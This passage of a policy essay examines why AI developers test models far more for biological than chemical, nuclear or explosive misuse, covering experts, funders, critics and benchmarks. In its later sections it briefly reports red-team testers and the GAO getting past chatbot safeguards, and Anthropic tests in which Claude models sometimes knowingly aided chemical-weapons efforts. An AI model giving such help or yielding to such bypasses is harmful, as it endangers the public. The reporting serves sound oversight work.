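Companies may have brought in biologists because they already feared pandemics. If so, the experts' involvement was a result of the priority given to biological risk and does not explain it. This serious objection can be tested by looking at who was working on what before Anthropic published the first company thresholds in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December.

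OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It listed chemistry and nuclear risks among their fields, alongside biological risk and cybersecurity. One tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White of the University of Rochester, examined chemical weapons. He later co-founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology. FutureHouse wrote LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that Anthropic drew on for one of its ten biological evaluations in 2025.

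Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists in roughly the first half of 2023 and described the work that July. Its partner was Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy that had advised the government on biological risk for years. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024, which probably explains why Deloitte, better known for auditing, came to grade Anthropic's trials. In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, and his colleagues published a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise couldn't measure uplift because it had no comparison group without chatbots, but it was quick and easy to describe to a politician.

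So biosecurity specialists were working with both companies before either had a threshold. Chemists had some access too. White was testing GPT-4 for OpenAI at the same stage, and in 2022 an unnamed organisation asked Ekins to help test a language model. But chemists apparently lacked an organisation like Gryphon or SecureBio, with the staff and grants to turn one expert's brief session with a model into a test that could be repeated on later models.

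This puts the experts before the thresholds, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to their funders. Open Philanthropy took up biosecurity in the mid-2010s because it thought pandemics were among the likeliest causes of death on a very large scale. It had therefore judged the risk severe before most of these experts received their grants, and the experts later passed that judgement on to the companies.

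The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Severity helps explain why donors paid for biosecurity specialists in 2017. It doesn't explain why so few public nuclear specialists were working on chatbots in 2023, even though forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Nor does it explain why a company with limited time ran ten kinds of biology test and no chemistry tests. Once a company has biologists on contract, the easiest test to add is another biological one.

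No test case separates the influence of organised experts from that of developers' own beliefs about which risk was greatest. Such a case would need a developer who believed in 2022 that chemical or nuclear misuse was a greater danger than biological misuse, and who then either found specialists or failed to. Companies have published little about their early discussions, so it is unclear what they feared before they met the biologists.

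### Cybersecurity as a check

Cybersecurity is a partial test of this explanation, because the field has a huge expert community and cyberattacks have directly caused hardly any deaths. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity as a separate category since December 2023. Anthropic's May 2025 system card lists it as an area of potential catastrophic risk, although the company's policy then set no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The card reports seven groups of cybersecurity tests and no chemical tests. The WMDP benchmark has more questions on cybersecurity than on biology and chemistry combined.

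A ranking by deaths can't produce this result. OpenAI also counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe harm, so cyberattacks could qualify on economic damage alone, but none so far has come close to that threshold. NotPetya, the destructive program that Russia's military released in 2017, is usually described as the most expensive cyberattack to date, and the White House estimated that it cost about $10 billion. The case for tracking cyberattacks, like the case for biology, therefore rests on the possibility of something worse than anyone has yet seen.

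The expert explanation fits cyber risk much better. Security specialists work in almost every large company, including AI developers. They have long trained on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text. Developers could give these puzzles to a model with little change and mark the answers automatically. The Hewlett Foundation also funded people who could explain cyberattacks to governments. It says its decade-long Cyber Initiative "established cyber policy as a field" (Hewlett Foundation, 2026), though this is a funder's account of its own success, and the technical side of the field is much older.

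In July 2026 Hewlett also announced $100 million in new funding over five years for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The announcement covers power grids, water systems and hospitals, but doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons.

The attention to cybersecurity fits the tractability explanation as well as the expert one, though. The puzzles existed because there were experts to write them, but they are also easy to mark, and a model can break into a practice computer without harming anyone. Attacks happen every day, so a company can see actual misuse in its own records.

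AI companies' commercial work also made cyber risk easier for them to notice. They earn much of their money from models that write software, and a model that is good at writing software is often good at finding flaws in it. Their engineers could see this danger in their own product without an outside consultant. Hardly anyone at an AI company in 2023 would have noticed from their own work that a model was becoming useful to a weapons chemist.

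## The case that the balance is wrong

In February 2026 Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, who had run a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, complained that AI companies concentrate too much on pandemics. Nelson has spent her research career on biological threats, so she is an unlikely person to make that complaint if specialists mostly promote the dangers they know.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for TIME, welcomed the work on pandemics but argued that the field had fixed on one scenario, a "lone wolf virus terrorist", and left states and organised terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also argued that tests built around pandemic viruses reveal too little about chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread, even though attacks with these are more likely. They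 proposed partnerships in which staff with security clearances would combine governments' classified intelligence with companies' records of suspicious users.

They suggested that AI companies had retreated from some safety commitments partly because the companies lacked the classified data to fulfil them. This explanation fits nuclear weapons, where OpenAI cites secrecy, but fits chemistry less well, since Gupta and colleagues ran the same kind of trial in chemistry as in biology.

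### Who the critics are

Hersman's career fits the expert explanation. According to *Rebecca Hersman*, a profile by GovAI, the AI policy institute where she now works, she directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency until January 2025, with more than 2,200 staff and over $2.4 billion in programmes. The agency had funded Ekins's modelling of nerve agents. She had earlier led a project on nuclear issues at a Washington think tank and was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for countering weapons of mass destruction from 2009 to 2015. Someone with that background would quickly notice if AI companies were studying only one kind of weapon and one kind of attacker.

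Nelson came from the community whose priorities the article criticises. She was a doctor in Australia before she discovered effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cassidy Nelson*, an interview from her time at Oxford, she said that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction was worthwhile, however unlikely extinction was in any one year. Companies use similar reasoning to put biology first. She co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before becoming head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. Her academic work concerned deliberate biological threats and the detection of new pathogens, according to CLTR's *Cassidy Nelson*.

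Professional interest therefore explains Hersman's position better than it explains Nelson's. The partnerships they propose would give people with Hersman's experience a larger role, but that is no reason to reject the idea. The article also shows how well the biologists had made their own case. It opens with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, who went to the White House complex in 2023 to show officials what a chatbot had told him about causing a pandemic. Casagrande had founded Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that was testing Anthropic's models that year.

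### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons too. Hersman and Nelson object that making and using a nerve agent involves "an entirely different set of technical steps" from making and using a virus, so each needs its own tests.

OpenAI's use of biological results as a proxy for chemical risk can work even if the steps involved differ between biology and chemistry. It depends on models becoming dangerous in biology no later than in chemistry, because the biological result then triggers the safeguards for both in time.

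The best public comparison of AI models' abilities in biology and chemistry over time is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of testing. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and compared the models' answers with those of specialists, most of whom had doctorates. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60 per cent higher. Performance in chemistry lagged behind but was catching up quickly. On this evidence, models advanced in biology first, as OpenAI's approach requires.

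Part of that lead comes from comparing models with human experts, who averaged 38 per cent on the biology questions and 48 per cent on the chemistry ones. A model that scored 55 per cent on both sets would be about 45 per cent better than the biologists but only 15 per cent better than the chemists. On a subset of questions about fixing failed experiments, the experts scored higher in biology (44 per cent) than in chemistry (38 per cent). Whether models look more advanced in biology or chemistry therefore depends partly on how hard the examiners made each set, and neither set measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

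Evidence closer to weapons gives less support for using biology as a proxy for chemistry. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the model gave expert-standard help far more often in chemistry than in biology, and a company that had run only the biological part would have missed this. The company would still have reached the right conclusion about chemical uplift, because the model gave no material uplift in either domain.

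The ratings that Anthropic collected for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 support the same conclusion. Specialists rated the model's help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists gave it 3, comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it 0. Three ratings are too few to show that the model was better at chemistry, but a company with only a biological panel would not have learned that chemists disagreed so sharply.

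The dispute over the High threshold makes little practical difference for OpenAI's strongest models. The company has treated its leading models as High since July 2025, so the chemical safeguards should apply whatever the result of a chemical test. The proxy still matters for smaller models that score below High on biology, and for the Critical threshold, which largely concerns new kinds of weapon. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI can use an argument from critics of the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, who thought new chemical agents would add little to the danger of existing ones. The proxy is therefore least safe for a model that is unremarkable in biology but good enough at chemistry to help with known agents.

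Separate chemical tests have begun to appear. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with advice from American government specialists, including those at the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. It tests whether models help when the same chemical answer could serve research or do harm, but it is not an uplift trial. The benchmark came out in October 2026, 20 months after the agreement behind it.

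### Likelier attacks and larger ones

Hersman and Nelson put "lesser" in quotation marks when describing chemical and explosive attacks because such attacks could still kill many people and devastate communities. The companies reply with the expected-harm argument that even a tiny chance of a pandemic can outweigh frequent smaller attacks. The critics don't offer their own estimates, but some evidence supports them. Terrorists have carried out far more chemical attacks than biological ones, and some attackers have used chatbots.

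Most of the public cases involve explosives. In January 2025 Las Vegas police said a soldier who had blown up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. He killed himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and warned against illegal activity. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to the FBI's complaint against an alleged accomplice, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

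Organised groups have used chatbots too. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research that found members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model for propaganda, combat operations and designing explosive devices. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, the report included six cases in which people used Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, such as missiles, armed drones and bombs.

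Government testers have found the same weakness. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a study published in November 2026 in which the Government Accountability Office got past the refusals of four leading chatbots and obtained attack plans it considered viable, two of them for bombings.

These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that chatbots made the attacks possible or worse. The Las Vegas attacker had served in the special forces. Boko Haram had been bombing people for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. Court papers and police statements usually record what someone asked, but rarely establish what he would have done with a search engine instead. Uplift trials are designed to make that comparison, which isn't possible from the public cases.

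The cases also bear on only part of the critics' argument. Hersman and Nelson fault companies for not reporting whether their models could help with chemical or explosive attacks, but the known attacks provide evidence only about explosives. Conventional explosives are not one of the four CBRN categories, and the frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic set no separate threshold for them. Companies instead cover them under general rules against violence and terrorism. That may be reasonable, since armed groups have long known how to make explosives, but it leaves the most common type of publicly known AI-assisted attack outside the system that companies built for dangerous capabilities.

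Several people who work on biological risk told The Irish Times they worried that AI might lower the barriers for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway. But the sect killed people with a nerve agent after its attempts with anthrax had failed, so the case gives at least as much reason to test AI models for help with chemical weapons as for help with biological ones.

### What a narrow focus costs

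Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defended the priority given to biology. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), he accepted OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear and radiological weapons as a main category. He considered biological weapons "by far the biggest of the four threats", thought prioritising was important, and was satisfied that the demoted risks were still getting their proper share of attention. He gave no figures to support these views.

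Mowshowitz's view of the nuclear change is useful evidence because he was hard on the rest of the document. He objected strongly when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and demoted the ability of models to copy themselves. He also rejected OpenAI's principle of tracking only dangers that it can name and measure, arguing that a company should evaluate risks long before they become problems. Hersman and Nelson could use that argument against his view of the nuclear change, since OpenAI made the change partly because nuclear risk is hard to measure. He could answer that a company should keep looking for unfamiliar dangers and still put most of its effort into the largest known one.

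The defenders also argue that people can be protected against a danger that nobody has measured well. OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, and Anthropic's usage rules forbid help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 essay on biological risk that the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 covered certain tasks related to all four, but that biological weapons had been a major early focus of both its safety measures and its tests. A rule can therefore cover chemistry while most of the work on enforcing it goes into biology.

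AISI found signs of this in models released up to October 2025. Its testers broke through the safeguards of every system they tried. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer harmful biological requests, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI often found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to defeat. It gave two reasons. Companies may build extra monitoring for one subject only, and a subject with few legitimate uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary customers. Chemistry has many legitimate uses, so weaker protection there may partly reflect how hard it is to block only the harmful requests.

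The day before the TIME article appeared, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in some of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer. Anthropic considered the overall risk it was assessing low but not negligible. The finding concerned the models' willingness to help, which training can change, and did not establish how useful their help would have been.

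More recent results are better for the defenders. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safeguard-testing company Gray Swan, scores 54 models separately on chemical and biological misuse. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological ones, which is not a meaningful difference. This is only one model, and the method differs from AISI's, which measured how long an expert needed, but the result shows that a developer can protect against both about equally well. It also shows that an outside organisation can easily check this once someone has written the chemical test.

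Hersman and Nelson's complaint about states and groups is harder to settle. Novices are convenient to study because a company can recruit untrained people and give half of them a chatbot, but nobody can recruit a secret weapons programme. A government can also run an openly published model on its own computers, where no company can watch or block it, and AISI estimated that such models were only four to eight months behind the best commercial ones. On this view, a company's safeguards do the most good against individuals, so it makes sense to study individuals first.

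But state-linked researchers do use commercial models. According to The Western Journal, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable military potential. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its 2025 models aimed mainly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, because the models were too weak to help sophisticated users. It could no longer rule out such help from its newer models, so it restricted a much wider range of biological research questions. The company had thus found the novice scenario too narrow, as the critics argued, although it widened its protections mainly within biology.

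Researchers had already recognised the limits of the lone-attacker scenario. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, studied individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It described this as one narrow pathway and noted that anthrax and misuse by states need separate analysis. In August, RAND (2026) went further in a plan with nine kinds of safeguard. Its researchers reasoned that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, whereas higher costs or a greater chance of being caught are more likely to deter a state or well-funded group. Their plan covers only biological attacks. So researchers are widening the range of attackers they consider sooner than the range of weapons.

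Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". If so, ignoring chemical queries would weaken protection against pandemics too. They give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo went mostly in the other direction, from failed biological attacks to a chemical one, though a single case can't settle the question. There is better support for the weaker claim that a group may try several kinds of weapon, and that is enough reason for a company to connect warnings from different subjects.

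Studying chemical risk would still take money and staff. Mowshowitz is right that a team can't study everything, and time spent on chemistry is taken from other work. But biology is no longer short of funds. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A chemical trial on the scale of the one by Gupta and colleagues would probably cost a small fraction of that. The case for leaving chemistry until later was stronger when biology had only a few weak tests.

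### What would count against each side

Neither the companies nor their critics have published a list of findings that would change their minds. OpenAI comes closest in its Preparedness Framework, where it commits to reviewing its tracked categories periodically or when it learns "significant new information". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes. The framework doesn't specify what new information about chemical weapons would be enough to end the use of biological tests as a proxy. The table lists the findings that should matter to each side if it follows its own reasoning.

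| Dispute | Evidence against the companies | Evidence against the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Biological tests as a proxy | A model scores low in biology but gives novices material help with chemical weapons | Over several generations, models become dangerous in biology first on matched tests |
| Likelier, smaller attacks | Chemical or explosive attacks become more frequent or deadlier, and investigators trace this to chatbots | Attacks stay at their old level after years of widespread chatbot use |
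| Cost of a narrow focus | Chemical safeguards fail much more often than biological ones across many models | The two kinds of safeguard hold equally well, including against organised groups |

Researchers could test the proxy soonest, by running the same models through matched trials in both subjects. So far only Gupta and colleagues have come close to this, and they tested one model. Researchers would have to repeat the trials as models improve, because a single comparison can't show which danger arrives first.

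The claim that AI makes attacks more likely will take longer to check, but chemical attacks at least have a baseline. Tin and colleagues counted 347 in 49 years, about seven a year. If attacks came independently at that rate, a year with 14 or more would happen by chance only about once in 80 years. Real attacks come in clusters, so investigators would want to see several such years and evidence of what the attackers had asked a chatbot. A lasting rise would still reflect badly on companies that had put chemical weapons second, and no rise would weaken the critics' case that AI makes these attacks more likely.

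A lack of incidents so far is much weaker evidence against people who fear a pandemic, because they expect most years to pass without one. Some have still made forecasts that others can check. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that within a year he expected an alarming jump in AI's biological abilities, and potentially a real, society-wide biological weapons incident. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen, but these can be proved wrong only after someone carries out such an attack.
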